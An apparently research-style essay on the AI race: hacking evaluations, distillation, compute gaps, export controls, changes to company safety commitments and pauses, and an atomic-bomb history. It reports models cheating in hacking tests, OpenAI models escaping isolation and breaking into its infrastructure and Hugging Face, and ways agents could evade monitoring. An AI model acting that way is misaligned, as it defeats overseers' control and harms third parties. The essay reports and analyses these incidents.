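AISI tests how well AI models can attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI judged the two models' abilities similar. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

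Anthropic lost its sole lead and soon regained it. But ten attempts are too few to rank close competitors. If two models each had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The results show how fast OpenAI's models improved, but not that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic, because AISI had yet to report results for other developers' models on Zero Energy.

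The tests have other weaknesses as measures of a race. AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. It also found that letting models use more computing power during a test changes both their scores and how fast the frontier seems to move.

### Routes of imitation

The fastest honest way to catch up is to work out a method independently after learning that it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched after the first had run it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1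 is speculative. These cases show that followers can catch up quickly with little public information, but they don't rule out that the followers had help.

Published papers help leaders as well as followers, so a paper can speed up the whole industry without bringing followers any closer to the leaders. DeepSeek has published its more efficient training methods, and richer companies can use them on far more chips. Some methods, such as the transformer, also save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs.

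Staff who change jobs also carry knowledge to and from the leading companies. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, while others have moved from universities to the largest companies. Higher pay gives the leaders an advantage in hiring. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. No one has measured how many months a departing researcher saves a new employer.

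An open model gives followers more than a paper does, because they can run it, study it and train it further. The supply of open models depends on what companies decide to release. After DeepSeek published R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta, once the most prominent American advocate of open models, has moved toward closed ones.

Stealing a finished model would be the quickest route, because the copy would work as well as the original from the first day. The persistent lag of several months suggests that rivals aren't routinely releasing stolen copies of the best models. It is only weak evidence about theft of code or research notes, since the results would look to outsiders like unusually fast independent work. It also can't show whether a government or company has stolen a model and kept it for its own use.

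### How much distillation explains

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers or use the stronger model as a grader. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation can bring a smaller model close to the original, though more so in mathematics than in science. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. The mathematics results alone would overstate how well distillation substitutes for original work.

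Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs to reach a given level of ability by a factor of several. If the reduction were fourfold, a follower with 10% of the leader's computing power could do as well as if it had 40%. The follower's model would still need to learn by trial and error, because copying answers doesn't produce reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

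American officials think distillation explains much more. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, cited one unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

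Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. American companies do routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

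It is hard to tell from test results whether a developer distilled a rival's model. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. A distilled model would probably be weak at tasks the original model refuses to perform, but so would a model whose developer had worked on other skills.

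scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration instead, and found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on one index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, as could the general ease of following a known path, or training aimed at the tests in that index. Better evidence would come from what happens after American companies block the accounts involved. If distillation is the main cause, Chinese progress should slow noticeably within a model generation, provided that access to chips doesn't change at the same time.

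### Computing power as a barrier

A follower that knew exactly how a new model worked would still have to train its own, which might take three months. In practice, it must also run experiments to find out which details matter. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the two companies combined.

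Chinese developers cannot easily close this gap with domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's November 2026 comparison, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, puts this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

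The comparison covers two sites rather than whole countries, and a Chinese developer can also rent computing power abroad. But Huawei's production faces the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, a component that advanced AI chips need, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should rise to ninefold. Multiplying these figures, Nvidia's total lead in computing power would shrink from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

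Software is another obstacle to training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial customer traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

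A tenfold gap in computing power produces a lag of only months, partly because the frontier moves so quickly that even a short lag means a large difference in capability. Followers also avoid some of the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI thinks the ratio between the two sides' computing power has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the lag has also stayed roughly constant.

### How governments have responded

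The United States has tried, inconsistently, to keep computing power scarce for Chinese developers by limiting sales of advanced chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the limits tight. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

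That month, the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has reason to stress the harm. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the restrictions could result in a lag of up to nine months, which is only slightly longer than the lag CAISI measured before the new rule.

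In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so it would leave those routes of imitation largely open.

Controls on distillation act faster than controls on chips. Blocking access to a model's outputs immediately deprives followers of new training data. Chip controls take longer to affect progress because followers keep the chips they have, but the effect grows as each generation of models needs more computing power. Over many years, chip controls may also encourage China to build a stronger chip industry.

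### Whether automated research would stretch a lead

All these measurements come from a period when people did most AI research. Epoch AI expects the leaders' own AI systems to speed up their research substantially within a few years, which could widen their lead over followers even if the ratio of computing power between them stayed the same.

Whether the lag in months grows depends on what followers gain when they reach the same point. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and both developers advance one unit a month. The leader then builds a system that doubles its research speed. Six months later the follower builds an equivalent system and doubles its speed too. By then the leader is 12 units ahead instead of six, but the follower is still six months behind.

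If the follower has fewer chips to run its automated researchers, so that its speed rises by only half, the lag grows by about a week every month. It reaches 7.5 months a year after the leader's speed-up and 10.5 months after two years. Secrecy could have a similar effect, since a leader that kept its best systems internal would give followers nothing to distil and little to study.

In the first case, a constant lag still becomes more dangerous because six months covers twice as much progress. If a decisive strategic advantage depends on the difference in capability, the leader could gain one even if its lead in time stayed the same.

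Forecasters disagree about how soon this will be tested. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

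The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The previous forecast and Erdil's 20% estimate describe slightly different events, but Erdil's probability is lower even though it covers an extra year.

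Whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2040 may matter more to followers than how far behind they are now. If it happens in 2027, China will still have far fewer chips than the United States, and a follower that is eight months behind could fall further and further behind. By 2040, Chinese manufacturers would have had more than a decade to catch up, so today's ratio of computing power would be a poor guide to who could run the most automated researchers.

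## Company conduct: safety commitments and secrecy under competition

The companies closest to automating their own research have written rules about how they will treat their rivals. When a company changes one of these rules, it usually has to explain why, so the changes are some of the best evidence of how competition affects safety.

### Rules that mention rivals

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worried that AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

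The promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, and the two would settle the details case by case. The promise applied only if the rival was ahead, so it did not cover a race between several companies at about the same level, which is roughly the position of the leading American developers today.

Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, dropped the promise to help a careful rival finish first. Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. On that view, helping any one rival finish first would be a mistake. Competition may also have contributed, since the promise might soon have obliged OpenAI to help Anthropic, but that is only an inference from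 the timing.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, stating that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

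The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, but not abandon them. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little risk. If every follower reasoned this way, safeguards across the industry would fall towards those of the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

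Anthropic has given the fullest explanation for changing a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes a commitment to pause development if it lacked them. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says the old commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them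 unilaterally".

By Anthropic's own account, competition was a main reason it eased its safety restrictions. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These admissions are fairly strong evidence because they made Anthropic look less principled. But the company also said that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid, a reason unrelated to rivals.

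Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal EA Forum post by someone at Anthropic, replies that earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

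Anthropic's new policy has three commitments about competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
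- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, it will match their safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The table compares what OpenAI's two documents and Anthropic's policy require in three situations.

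| Situation | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI framework, 2025 | Anthropic policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful rival is about to reach AGI first | Stop competing and help | No special rule | Match its safety, if all close rivals are careful |
| A careless rival releases a risky system | No special rule | May weaken safeguards, on four conditions | No promise to delay |
| Every rival is far behind | No special rule | No special rule | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |

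None of these rules requires a company to slow down when a careless rival is close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety most when a rival is close. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it has not promised to pause.

When a rival becomes careless, a company can revise its own safety commitments more easily than it can change the law. OpenAI has published a separate framework showing how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Law explains documents of this kind better than competition does.

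### Testing and release

There is less evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions 2025 reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. The article's account is second-hand, and OpenAI was adopting automated tests backed by in-depth reviews, which could be faster without being less thorough. The dispute over GPT-5.2's release date doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests either.

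The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Even if the report is right, further evidence would be needed to show that OpenAI disbanded the team because of its rivals.

The best evidence of a gap in safety comes from OpenAI itself. In the summer of 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the systems meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal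 Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) adds outside evidence, describing several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring as of July.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such training of models at or above the level of its Sol model. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is a rare measurement of how much caution draws on resources a developer could spend on speed, a tradeoff that is only an assumption in the models of safety. But a company without rivals would also want to save that computing power, so this motive may explain the earlier gap as much as competition does.

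Anthropic has faced doubts too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. METR later reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

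Companies have also held models back. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because it might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, which it had been preparing for weeks. The short interval therefore isn't evidence of a rushed release, but nobody can tell whether a company without competitors would have waited longer.

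### The turn towards pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Three weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

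Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to pause, and new evidence of danger best explains why it did. OpenAI pointed to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability, and said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Political pressure may have contributed. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents, and lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

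OpenAI had paused only particular training runs, so it did not contradict its announcement when it began training a new internal model ten days later. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour about a rival, it set that model to work on the Millennium problems. This shows that a company can slow one part of its work while racing in another.

Meanwhile, senior researchers were saying the race was unsafe. On 6 September, the day after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two days later, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly".

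On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

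Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Within a day Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the call.

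On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and government power to block dangerous training. He still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment.

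The table lists the slowdowns that the companies themselves have confirmed.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it slowed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| August | OpenAI | Release of Astra | Until 3 September |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
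| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is two months, as it was between three leading models in late 2025, the delay could use up about three quarters of it. Anthropic would probably lose less than that, because it can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

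Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model with help from the last one. If all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would cut the number of models it built each year by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by about 43%. In practice the company could keep working with its older models, so either wait would slow it less.

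Anthropic may be approaching the threshold at which its commitments about competitors apply. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which is a doubling in the overall pace of progress from the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Even if it had, a company only a few months ahead would be unlikely to have clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Anthropic therefore appears to have chosen the six-week delay without its policy requiring it.

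### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, such as by keeping out competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Others made similar complaints about the September call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to help set. The companies also want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call "a ruse". Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared five companies' proposals and noted opposition from some competitors, advocates and governments.

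The critics are right that a leading developer has a commercial incentive to support limits on the whole industry. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, so it would support such limits whether it sincerely feared a catastrophe or wanted to protect its position.

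The steps a company takes alone are better evidence of its motives. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have no reason to delay its own training, so Anthropic's delay counts against the charge that this was its only aim. But six weeks is a modest sacrifice, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, though one day's trading can't show why. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, but the wording of an actual bill would be a better test.

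Other sceptics doubt that a slowdown can last. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin adds that both had been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September call. But Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

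The US government was also reluctant to pause. Four days before Amodei's first essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would carry on, Curi and colleagues reported. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing through collective action and government intervention, but left concrete proposals for later.

Placing outside evaluators inside companies addresses the problem of trust most directly, because the evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the industry. But evaluators can't vouch for a developer that keeps them out, so they would do little to answer Bessent's objection unless Chinese companies also took part.

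*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Because the second question combined two issues, some of the 63% may have objected mainly to data centres. Public pressure probably made it easier for companies to call for regulation, but the timing and content of their own pauses fit the security problems more closely.

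### Stronger models kept for internal use

A company can delay releases without slowing its research. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control, and many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

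The report relies heavily on unnamed employees, but OpenAI has confirmed that its Navier–Stokes proof in September came from an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back.

Safety is a plausible reason to withhold these models, but competition would encourage the same behaviour. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, while its owner can still use it for research. A shortage of computing power may also be a reason, since it makes a very large model harder to offer to the public. OpenAI's decision to publish the proof doesn't rule out a competitive motive, because a company can gain from showing that it is ahead while hiding how it got there, as in Kocourek's model.

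How a company treats a model internally is better evidence of its motives, because a company worried about safety would restrict its own use as well. In August, OpenAI kept many Astra training and research tasks on hold until they met stricter security standards, and it prioritized safety work. Its November guidelines, *Managing frontier AI risk*, call for alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a smaller restriction of the same kind. But both companies still use AI to speed up their research, so they keep much of the competitive benefit of an unreleased model.

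OpenAI's 2018 Charter predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and did not give competition as a reason. But competition probably explains secrecy about training methods like o1's better than safety does, since rivals stood to gain a great deal from learning how o1 worked. The safety case for secrecy is much stronger for models that can break into well-protected systems.

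Secrecy at one company, whatever the motive, can make another less likely to hold back. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and that evidence is harder to get when competitors keep their models secret. A company that withholds a dangerous model may therefore leave its rivals unsure whether they can slow down without falling behind.

### The restricted cryptography findings

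In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced weaknesses that Claude had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to newer findings. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

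The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses they had reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

Danger and government pressure explain this secrecy better than competition does. A company protecting a commercial advantage would have little reason to coordinate its announcement with its closest rival. Both companies may still benefit if other developers don't learn their findings, and a joint statement doesn't prove that they shared the details with each other.

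Other developers and potential attackers also learn from the statement that AI can find important weaknesses in cryptography, even though the methods aren't revealed. By Choi's reasoning, this should encourage those who had doubted the search was worthwhile. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind in this field, as most measurements suggest they are in general, defenders may have only that long to replace vulnerable systems before others can find the same weaknesses.

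## History: the atomic bomb and the space race

By 1939 physicists had begun to suspect that uranium could power a bomb, and they had to decide whether to publish what they knew. Their choice was much like the one over the cryptography findings. Over the next 16 years, governments learned of their rivals' progress from scientific papers, sudden halts in publication, stolen reports and nuclear explosions. Many Soviet records are now open, so historians can compare how the Soviet Union reacted to each kind of signal.

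### Szilard's attempt to withhold fission results

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If the split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was thinking about chain reactions years before anyone discovered fission. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

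Szilard revived the idea in early 1939, when groups in New York and Paris were testing whether fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who led the work at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" He later agreed to delay his group's papers, but by then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had published its finding that fission does release neutrons. On 31 March a friend of Szilard's cabled Joliot's team to ask it to hold back its next results. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date and postpone printing, so nobody would lose credit. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed to it.

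Joliot refused within a week. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees with little standing. They feared losing the credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of earlier work in Washington, so they thought the secret was already out.

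On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Weart credits the paper with setting off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

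Secrecy about methods came later and worked better. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon would work, and a senior physicist at Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They might have caught the error if they had seen the American measurement. By the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit had also persuaded journal editors, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, who decided which ones to withhold.

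MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's case study of whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the risk. Weart's history supports a mixed answer. Szilard failed to suppress the news that a chain reaction was feasible, but helped to keep useful methods from Germany. He also helped to start the American bomb programme by working with Albert Einstein to alert President Roosevelt in August 1939.

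### What Flerov inferred from silence

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist training as an air force engineer, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and concluded from this censorship that the Americans had a secret project. According to The New York Review of Books, he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

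Soviet intelligence drew the same conclusion. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Shamberg (2001) describes how Leonid Kvasnikov, head of the intelligence service's scientific department, noticed the missing papers and told agents abroad to find out where the research was going on. Shamberg doubts that Flerov's letter was decisive, because Stalin's government was also receiving many spy reports.

The journals' silence was weaker evidence of a bomb project than it seems in hindsight, since physicists also stopped publishing when they moved to radar or other war work. Suppose Flerov had thought there was a 30% chance of a secret bomb project. If such a project was certain to stop publication and ordinary war work had a 40% chance of stopping it, the silence should have raised his estimate to about 52%. That would justify sending spies, but hardly a vast programme in a country under invasion. Silence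 is just as ambiguous in Song and Zhao's model.

In July 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and might take two or three years. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian explains that Roosevelt heard a summary of the report that October and told his advisers to go ahead. A Soviet agent's copy reached Moscow the same month, but nobody acted on it.

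Holloway's first reason is that the German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that was years away had to wait. His second is that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the British of feeding his agents false information. Another report, about German work, came by a different route, and in September 1942 Stalin approved a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

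Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit such intelligence with overturning the Soviet belief that nobody could build the weapon in the foreseeable future. But this led to only a small project, whose main laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. Its director, Igor Kurchatov, complained to Beria that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of Soviet Nuclear Program, to Lavrenti Beria*). The Soviet leaders were like a firm that has learned a task is feasible but still finds it too expensive to pursue.

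### The fear of a German bomb

The physicists who urged Roosevelt to act had good reason to worry about Germany, where scientists had discovered fission. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how the German army began recruiting the country's leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, for a uranium project in September 1939.

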